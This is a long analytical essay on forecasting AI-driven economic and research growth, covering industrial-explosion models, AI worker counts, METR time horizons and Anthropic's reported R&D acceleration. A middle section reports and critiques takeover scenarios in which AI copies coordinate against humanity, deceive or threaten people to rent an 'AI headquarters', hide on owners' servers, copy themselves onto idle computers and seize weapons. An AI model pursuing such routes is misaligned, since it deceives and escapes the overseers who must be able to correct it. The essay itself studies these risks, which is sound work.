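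Other economists agree with the basic argument. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of full automation and found that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate, since machines could then make more machines. Automating research as well would speed up growth further, but automating research might not be enough on its own.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) extends the argument from minds to physical work. In its forecast, growth begins with AI telling human workers what to do. Better instructions might double each worker's output, better management might triple each company's output, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Together these changes would produce a one-time increase of about tenfold in physical output.

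After that, robots would do the physical work, including building more robots. Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways:

- **From factories.** American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, which suggests that they could duplicate these in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
- **From robots.** A humanoid robot that works day and night at a good worker's pace might produce $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would raise the cost and stretch this to between one and two years, but free AI management and design might bring it back to about a year.

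These calculations assume cheap, abundant AI labour but today's physical technology. Forethought is not very confident in the result and also gives a looser estimate of a few years.

The doubling time would then fall as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought estimates from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. The whole series would end after six years, much like Solomonoff's. Forethought doubts that the doubling time could fall below days or weeks. It uses fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, as a guide to how fast something with a brain can reproduce.

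In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate that allows no new technology. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and can control robots, but never becomes superintelligent. He uses American government records of what 402 industries buy from one another. A steel mill, for example, buys ore, electricity and machinery, and machinery makers buy steel. From these records and the equipment each industry owns, he calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

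Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Even if robots and AI chips cost ten times as much as he expects, output would still double in a little over two years.

An economy like this grows fast but does not accelerate, because its technology never changes. It is therefore an explosion in a looser sense than Solomonoff's. The fast growth also takes years to begin, since today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

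An automated economy that doubled every year would not make AI hardware grow much faster than it does now. If a dollar kept buying 1.5 times as much computing power each year, total computing power would grow threefold a year, compared with 2.5-fold recently. But much of the recent growth came from shifting more of the world's money into chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. An automated economy could keep up similar growth without spending an ever larger share of its output on chips.

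### Objections to the robot economy

Energy is one of the harder constraints. In *The AI industrial explosion*, a series of forum posts, Binder calculates that building enough capital for a fourfold expansion of the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs. A commenter objected that the four hours of battery storage in his calculation would not make solar power reliable. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive.

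Other materials matter less, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Binder expects that as the best deposits run out, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines will need two to three times as much equipment per tonne. By his figures, harder metal mining would lengthen the doubling time by little more than a week.

People choose how much of their output to reinvest. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. A commenter asked who would want so much more stuff, and others replied that countries might build weapons or pursue huge ideological projects. Binder expects competition to push companies and governments to reinvest most of their output. These motives are plausible, but we can't tell from the production records how strong they would be.

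The sharpest disagreement in the comments was about chips. One commenter thought the industry might be unable to double its most advanced production every year, however much money it received, because its machines are so complex and take so long to build. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to start early and build extra capacity. But chip production can still cause a long delay if only a few companies know how to do the work. His calculation also relies on an estimate that one AI server can replace over a hundred workers, and plausible values for the computing power behind that estimate span four orders of magnitude.

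If chip production lagged behind, the economy might produce many more robots and much more steel while computing power, and with it the number of AI minds, grew more slowly. A forecaster should therefore track the physical economy and computing power separately.

Regulation could slow the process at almost any stage. Binder argues that stopping it would be very hard because any country that allowed the robots would soon become far richer than those that did not. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban in one country would last. It is a weaker reason to doubt a joint effort by the few countries that control advanced chipmaking, at least until other countries learned to make the chips themselves.

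Binder's work is therefore better evidence of what an automated economy could do than of what people would let it do. A forum user who shared an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), similarly complained that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

### Feedback across the whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. For example, better software can help chip designers, and better chips can help researchers in every field. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if these two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

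World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money. Every dollar spent running AI must eventually produce more than a dollar of output, which the economy can spend on more AI.

Two loops that are too weak separately can satisfy the condition together. Suppose r, the returns to research, is 0.8 for software, so progress on fixed hardware slows down. Suppose also that each doubling of software efficiency pays for 0.3 of a doubling in hardware. Research effort then rises by 1.3 doublings, which produces 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 further doublings of software. Each round is slightly larger than the one before, so growth accelerates. With 0.2 of a doubling in hardware, each round would be 0.96 times as large as the one before, and growth would slow down.

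A forecaster who tested software on fixed hardware would miss this kind of acceleration. The acceleration would also be hard to classify as software-driven or hardware-driven, since it would slow if either software or hardware stopped improving.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that growth reached infinity within six years if AI did all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. This happened even though there were tasks AI could not yet do, as long as automation advanced quickly enough. The result suggests that even modest automation outside the AI industry could matter a lot. But the simulation does not show that hardware could grow explosively while software stood still, because it assumes that AI does all the software research.

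Ord's point about generation time also suggests that six years is too early, because hardware has the longest delays. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* allows five to 20 years, rather than a few months, for the loops outside software to transform the world without superintelligence.

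## Judging when greater numbers become greater influence

An automated economy could run billions of AI workers, but their numbers alone would not determine their influence. Work turns into influence when it earns money, wins a decision-making position, or brings control of machines or weapons. A million agents that write reports nobody reads have almost no influence. At the other extreme, Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal would need only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war.

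A forecaster also has to ask whose influence is growing. If a company's million agents do what the company wants, most of the extra influence belongs to the company. AI systems gain influence of their own if they pursue other aims, or if people stop checking their decisions.

### Decisive and major strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. The size of the lead needed depends on how capable everyone else is. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may also have to withstand every attack.

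High productivity does not guarantee this kind of power. The discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented that even this would bring only a modest share of world output. If the team's work was initially worth what it cost, a 10,000-fold gain would make it worth $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output at the time. A thousandfold gain would make it worth $1 trillion, less than world military spending.

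Another commenter thought the team could settle for taking control of the main armies or stealing what others produced. Christiano considered it much more likely that governments would confiscate a dominant firm's assets than that the firm could steal the world's resources and get away with it. A very productive company still depends on courts and armies it does not control. The one exception he allowed was that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% before anyone could react.

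Cortés and Pizarro each set out with a few hundred men and conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, though commenters pointed out that the Spanish also benefited from European diseases, hostages and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, replied that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans. The conquests are weak evidence that better technology wins by itself, but they suggest that counting AIs could badly understate their influence.

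Sotala proposes a lower threshold than Bostrom's, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough power to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI that wrecked civilization and destroyed itself would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. Even an AI that wanted to rule the world might act at this lower level, because if it waited, a rival AI could act first. Skill at hacking or designing pathogens might be enough, so an AI could reach the threshold while still worse than people at most other things.

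### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could overpower humanity without being smarter than people, but they would need to rival humanity in numbers and resources and work together against it. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, call this scenario an AI "population explosion".

The argument starts with a system, built around 2036, that can do anything a person can do by working remotely. Karnofsky took rough figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation such a system would need by comparing it with the human brain:

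1. Training the system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second.
3. The computation that went into training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years.
4. It could equally run about 317 million copies for one year.

That would be about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. The running cost in step 2 is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but Karnofsky also chose a fairly low training cost, to match an early arrival date. He says Cotra's central figures for both would give even more copies.

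Some readers asked whether a company that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run copies of the model afterwards. Karnofsky replied that if investors would pay for a speculative project, they would probably pay as much again once it had succeeded, and that computing would soon become cheaper. This is a good answer for a company with a working product, though the company might prefer to rent the copies out than put them all to work on one project.

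The copies would then have to turn their work into power. Karnofsky imagines them earning money through trading and inventions, and using it to rent more computers. Because people could shut down the data centres, the copies would also need an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run safely. They might get people to rent one for them through payment, deception or threats, or hide what they were doing on their owner's servers. From there they could develop weapons or take over existing ones.

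Keeping the number of AIs low might not prevent this. If most of the world's computers were not running AI, they would amount to a hardware overhang that people had created on purpose, and a single escaped system could copy itself onto them.

### The count at today's running costs

Systems that reason at length before answering use more computation per task, so the same hardware runs fewer of them. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) gives figures for GPT-5, which uses roughly 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token and 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. GPT-5 therefore uses between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations on such a task.

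The largest training run of known size, according to Epoch AI, is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Combining the two gives a rough update of Karnofsky's calculation:

| | Karnofsky's 2036 system | Systems of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 10^30 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Operations per hour of human work | 3.6 × 10^17 | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Copies that could run for a year | 317 million | 95,000 to 5.7 million |

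The count is much lower because the training run is 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky assumed. His estimate of the computation needed to run each copy is within the current range, even though GPT-5 reasons at length. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, as they have since 2020, they would reach 10^30 operations in about 2030. But a system that matched people at everything might be larger than GPT-5 and reason for longer. If it needed a hundred times as much computation per hour as Karnofsky assumed, the computation used for a training run of 10^30 operations could run about 3 million copies.

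Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI used for running models could support about 7 million digital workers, each doing a person's eight-hour day of work, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. OpenAI's total computing power has since grown from about 1.1 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If nothing else had changed, OpenAI could now run about 11 million digital workers. Epoch AI stresses that the original 7 million could not replace 7 million employees, because the estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do.

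*Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a much lower figure of about 200,000 GPT-5 instances running in August 2025. The two estimates probably count different things. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Divided among 200,000 instances, that would be 1,100 tokens a second each, over a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought. The supplement puts little weight on comparing instances with people.

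Costs in dollars vary even more. Ord estimated that an hour's worth of human software work cost as little as $0.40 with Grok 4, but about $350 with OpenAI's o3 on tasks at the limit of its ability. A human engineer cost $120 an hour. For $10 billion, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a company could buy AI work equivalent to a year's work by 12.5 million full-time workers at the lower price, or 14,000 at the higher one.

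The $350 figure is probably too high. Ord acknowledges that METR estimated o3's price from that of an older model. His method also divides the budget allowed for each task by the system's time horizon, although the budget has to cover some tasks much longer than that. Epoch AI's estimate of $1 to $10 for an hour-long task is a better guide to the cost of ordinary work. But Ord is right that each system becomes much more expensive near the limit of its ability. A company might therefore afford millions of AI workers for routine jobs but only thousands for its hardest problems.

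More hardware may not always mean more copies. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* reasoned that the computing power used to train a model is also enough for the model to write roughly as much text as it learned from. Once developers run out of new text, the commenter expected them to use extra computing power to train larger models. The number of copies that the training hardware could run would then level off, while each copy became more capable. Developers have since found ways to train models on artificial text and by trial and error, so the limit may be less strict than the commenter expected.

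### Motives, trust and access

Several hundred million copies would be no threat to their owners if they did as they were told. Karnofsky's post simply assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could. The whole argument needs at least five premises:

| Premise | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Each copy can do any remote job as well as a person | Quality of the software |
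| Hundreds of millions of copies can run | Hardware and running costs |
| The copies share the aim of overpowering people | Motives |
| They can trust each other and keep their plans secret | Motives, and how well people monitor them |
| They get money, servers and weapons that people cannot take back | Access that people give them or fail to guard |

More hardware directly supports only the premise about the number of copies. It may also make access easier, because companies that can run more AIs will put them in more places.

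A critic on LessWrong disputed the premise about trust. The critic argued that companies would use AI to watch their AI workers, and that most methods that let AIs trust each other would also help their human overseers. If AIs plotted by email, for example, an overseer could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky answered that nobody should take effective oversight for granted, and that the question was outside the scope of his post. The critic replied that the ease of coordinating a revolt and the ease of controlling AI are linked, so a realistic scenario cannot treat them separately.

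The critic is right that the argument does not show that a takeover is likely. But the email example is a stronger objection when the AIs come from different developers, since copies of one model might arrive at the same plan without exchanging messages. In another discussion of the post, Karnofsky said it was unclear whether AIs would share goals or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people. He thought both were reasonably likely if developers built them in very similar ways.

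Other commenters pointed out that the AIs would still need physical workers, because without people, power stations would stop and computers would break down. One guessed that a minimal economy might need about a million human-shaped robots, while another thought the AIs could get by for decades on existing chips and salvaged parts. An industrial explosion would supply the robots, but until then the AIs would depend on people for repairs and electricity, however many copies were running.

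A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum examined what hundreds of millions of new workers would do in 2036. A manager who suddenly received a million staff would need job descriptions, a hierarchy and some way to check the work. New medicines and machines would need trials, factories and customers, so even a huge research effort might take years to earn money. The first developer would probably have only six months to two years before rivals caught up.

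The critic also expects governments to be closely involved. In a race between the United States and China, each might have its AIs work on weapons and surveillance in guarded sites with their own power supplies. Such a site could become Karnofsky's AI headquarters, so the AIs would not need to obtain one by stealth. The critic finds a takeover plausible but does not think it depends on hundreds of millions of copies. If that is right, the authority that governments give to AI would matter more than the number of copies they run.

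### Handing over tasks one at a time

Sotala describes another route, in which companies and governments hand tasks to machines because machines are cheaper, faster or more reliable. Each decision makes sense by itself, but together they could leave large parts of society under AI control without anyone planning a takeover and without a jump in intelligence.

Cheaper hardware could drive part of this process by itself. Suppose an insurer pays claims handlers $50 an hour, and an equally good AI costs $200. If hardware becomes 1.5 times cheaper each year, the AI will cost less than the staff after about three and a half years, even if its software never improves. The insurer may then let it decide who gets paid, which would give the AI more influence even though it is no more intelligent than before.

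This is limited to the tasks that existing AI can do. Sotala expects the remaining work to need more flexibility, which would give companies a growing incentive to develop more general AI. Companies might also lose control without formally handing it over. If an AI adviser had never been wrong, managers might be afraid to risk their jobs by ignoring it.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this kind of danger "accumulative" because smaller disruptions add up until society crosses a critical threshold. The best-known version is the "gradual disempowerment" that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. As *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarizes it, people would lose their roles as workers and economic decision-makers, AI-generated content would transform culture, and AI would run an efficient state without democratic participation. The same paper notes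 that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, AI comes to outperform human experts in many fields, so more copies of today's systems would not be enough to bring it about.

People may lose some influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AIs. More efficient teams could drive out people who work alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. Important work would then move away from human values while humans were still nominally doing it.

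*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by taxes on AI to one funded by oil. It argues that governments have less reason to serve their citizens when they do not need their work. The paper overstates the case in claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both states spend a lot of oil money on their citizens while giving them little political power, so they are better evidence that people can be comfortable without having much influence. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any and has remained one. This suggests the outcome depends heavily on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

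### Whether owners and institutions keep control

People depend completely on electricity grids but are not controlled by them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Legal authority is not a sufficient safeguard, because it could outlast real influence. For example, a company's board might keep the right to overrule its AI but no longer employ anyone who could tell when to do so.

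Christiano's point about confiscation is one of the better reasons to expect institutions to keep control. A government with an army can seize a data centre, however many AI workers run in it. But if governments replace soldiers and police with machines, they can seize it only if the machines obey them.

The LessWrong critic expected companies to keep their AIs under control but did not find that reassuring, because AIs, companies, states and individuals would each have some power and nobody knows how to make the whole system serve humanity.

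The owners of AI could also keep control of it while most people lost influence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that owners could turn economic power into political power, while workers lose the leverage their labour gives them. A strike is useless if the employer can run more copies of an AI that does the same work. In that case, growing numbers of AIs would increase the influence only of the people who owned the computers.

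## Telling the two kinds of growth apart from evidence

A forecaster who sees AI doing far more than it did a year ago can check which kind of growth better fits the evidence. Hardware-driven growth needs an expanding stock of chips to keep up its pace, whereas an intelligence explosion would keep accelerating with the chips it already had. The table assumes that the explosion is driven by improvements in software.

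| Sign | Hardware-driven growth | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Progress when hardware growth slows | Slows too, perhaps years later | Keeps accelerating |
| Performance at fixed compute | Improves at a steady rate, or not at all | Improves faster and faster |
| New problems solved by one copy against many | Many copies of an older system could have solved them | One copy solves problems that no number of older copies could |
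| Human share of AI research | May stay high or fall to almost nothing | Falls to almost nothing |
| Time between model generations | Depends on the supply of chips and the length of training runs | Usually shortens |
| Trend in r | Stays below 1 | Stays above 1 |

A slowdown in hardware would be the most direct test, but the result might take years because software could keep improving after the slowdown. The comparison between one copy of an AI and many copies is the only row in the table that is about the quality of thought.

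The share of important research done by people is informative only when it is high. If people still do most of that research, AI is not yet driving an explosion. Hardware may still limit growth even when people do almost none of it, because if r is below 1, growth requires more chips even when AI does all the research.

Generation time is an imperfect sign too. Extra chips can shorten a training run without any help from AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also shows that a constant generation time rules out growth to infinity in finite time, but not an explosion in the looser sense.

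Either kind of growth could produce many of the most striking developments, including exponentially rising test scores, falling prices, rapidly growing revenue, more frequent releases, solutions to famous problems and a growing share of code written by AI.

Even acceleration can fit both kinds of growth. Suppose that hardware and the number of human researchers each double every year, and that r is 0.7. While people do the research, software efficiency doubles 0.7 times a year, so effective compute doubles 1.7 times a year. Once AI does all the research, software efficiency settles at r·g/(1 − r), or 2.33 doublings a year, and effective compute doubles 3.33 times a year. Progress stays almost twice as fast as before, but it would slow down if the stock of chips stopped growing.

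### METR's time horizons

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The longest time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

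METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works, though it describes an earlier version of the test. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

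These tasks are tidier than most jobs. They need no knowledge of earlier conversations or of a company's code, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours. METR also found that AI agents did much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

The November update added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But weak judgment still matters for self-improvement, because someone has to decide which research is worth doing.

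The 3.6-month figure is weaker evidence of acceleration than it may seem. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with 107 days at the lower end of its range. The new figure, about 110 days, falls within that range. In any case, a constant doubling time indicates steady exponential growth.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If people took twice as long as METR thought on every task, for example, all the horizons would double but the growth rate would stay the same. The analysis could not test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If it did, those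 tasks would look shorter than they should, and the growth in horizons would look too slow.

Each doubling of the time horizon also can't be treated as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If horizons kept doubling at the same pace past 30 minutes, the underlying ability must have been improving faster than before.

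METR leaves out work that is easy to divide, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Running more copies of a model is therefore not an easy way to lengthen the time horizon, but a larger training run might be. This makes the time horizon better at separating growth in intelligence from growth in the number of copies than at separating software gains from hardware gains.

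At the start of the year, *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, offered a hardware explanation for the faster growth in horizons, which had risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold since. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Until then, a company can expand this kind of training much faster than its total computing power. The slowdown had not yet come by November 2026, when horizons were still growing about tenfold a year.

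### What the companies report

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. That account fits hardware-driven growth better than an explosion.

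AI completed 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes as of September, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. But only 11.9% of the proposed changes were fully autonomous, meaning that AI finished them with fewer than three rounds of human instructions.

But in an interview published a month later, on 29 November, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim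 the process ran without people.

The October and November statements could both be true. Research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so AI could do more of the work every year without speeding up progress. It would still be a major factor in the company's gains. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a run of four releases in five weeks, all of them versions of a single generation, Gemini 4. An interview remark is also weaker evidence about the pace of progress than a measured index.

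Anthropic reports larger effects. In a document it published in August 2026, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a filing to investors that autumn, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the highest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than extra computing power.

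Staff have given much higher figures for their own work. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain for Mythos, its largest class of model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions that figure and asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. By November, the gains staff reported informally had reached about twelvefold.

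These figures do not necessarily conflict, because speeding up researchers has a smaller effect on overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be for progress to double:

1. Progress comes from software and from larger training runs. If only software speeds up, it must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
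2. Software progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If they matter equally and only labour increases, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

This is close to the twelvefold figure from staff, but the agreement depends heavily on step 2. Anthropic would need nine times as much labour to make software improve three times as fast without running more experiments. If it also tripled its computing power for experiments, it would need only three times as much labour.

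The staff reports are not strong support either. METR (2026) considers surveys a useful addition to other evidence, but flawed because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

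Counts of code are even harder to interpret. Huxiu reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both put AI's share of their code at 80% to 90%. One commenter discussing Kwa's post on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. An AI company could likewise write far more code without making discoveries much faster.

### Anthropic's surge, row by row

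The best-documented surge of 2026 is Anthropic's. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

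Readers have to take much of the rest on trust. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

**Progress when hardware growth slows.** The surge provides no evidence on this row, because Anthropic's spending on computing kept rising.

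**Performance at fixed compute.** *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This suggests that the software improved faster than before. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

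However, training compute is only part of a company's hardware. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The objection is good, but Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it.

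The cause might also have been a change in training. A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, observes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did much the same in late 2025, and the post raises the possibility that AnthropicL made the same change in training later. This could also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, since OpenAI's speed-up falls mostly within the earlier period. METR believes that AI is now the main cause, which counts against this explanation, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

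It is fairly certain that Anthropic's software has improved faster than before, but much less certain how much of the improvement came from AI.

**New problems solved by one copy or by many.** The index scores individual models, so the surge cannot come only from running more copies. But it does not show whether an older model could have matched the new one by running many copies or by giving one copy many attempts.

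METR's results for GPT-5 show what such a comparison might reveal. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's time horizon, about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With enough attempts and a way to recognize a correct answer, GPT-5 might therefore have solved about two-thirds of the tasks. If a new model solved the remaining third, it would be solving tasks that GPT-5 probably could not solve with more attempts. Nobody has published this comparison for Anthropic's surge, and OpenAI did not make it for the Navier–Stokes run, so confidence on this row should be low.

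The surge may also be narrower than a single index suggests. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI progress, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a test in which models worked without external tools, but had too little early data to rule acceleration out.

**The human share of AI research** has clearly fallen, since the share of work that Anthropic's AI does with little supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolates from the company's data that its AI will lead internal research by mid-2027. Either kind of growth could produce this trend.

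People still seem to make some of the most important advances. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. Later AI systems are more capable, so this may no longer hold.

**The time between model generations.** Release dates do not measure this well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) notes that two of the unreleased models on METR's chart have the same dates as public models, and takes each pair to be versions of the same trained system. The models in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. The useful figure would be the time from when one model starts helping with research to when a better model that it helped build replaces it. Without that figure, this row supports neither diagnosis.

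**The trend in r.** Estimating r requires figures for both software progress and research effort. Suppose software efficiency had been growing threefold a year, or 1.58 doublings, and then grew 2.5 times as fast, the lower of Cotra's first estimates. That is about 4 doublings in a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have been doubling about 1.24 times a year, and AI has made each researcher more productive:

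| Gain in productivity per researcher over the year | Doublings in research effort | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 12× | 4.8 | 0.8 |

The calculation is crude, because it treats the year as a period of steady growth and leaves out computing power for experiments. But it shows that a larger productivity gain can be evidence against an explosion, because it means more effort went into the same amount of progress. Progress would keep accelerating without new chips if r were 1.2, but not if it were 0.8. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The surge does not show whether r is high enough for that, let alone whether it is rising or falling.

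### Why the diagnosis can fail

A year of progress at one company includes only a few models, and different curves can fit them about equally well. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same pace before and after. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that harder to believe. But dprkay found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. If the jump came from an unusually large training run, only the change in slope would be evidence of faster software progress.

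Longer records have the same weakness. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted six years of time-horizon data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR has not tried to predict a ceiling from the data, because growth that will later level off looks exponential at first, and tiny differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

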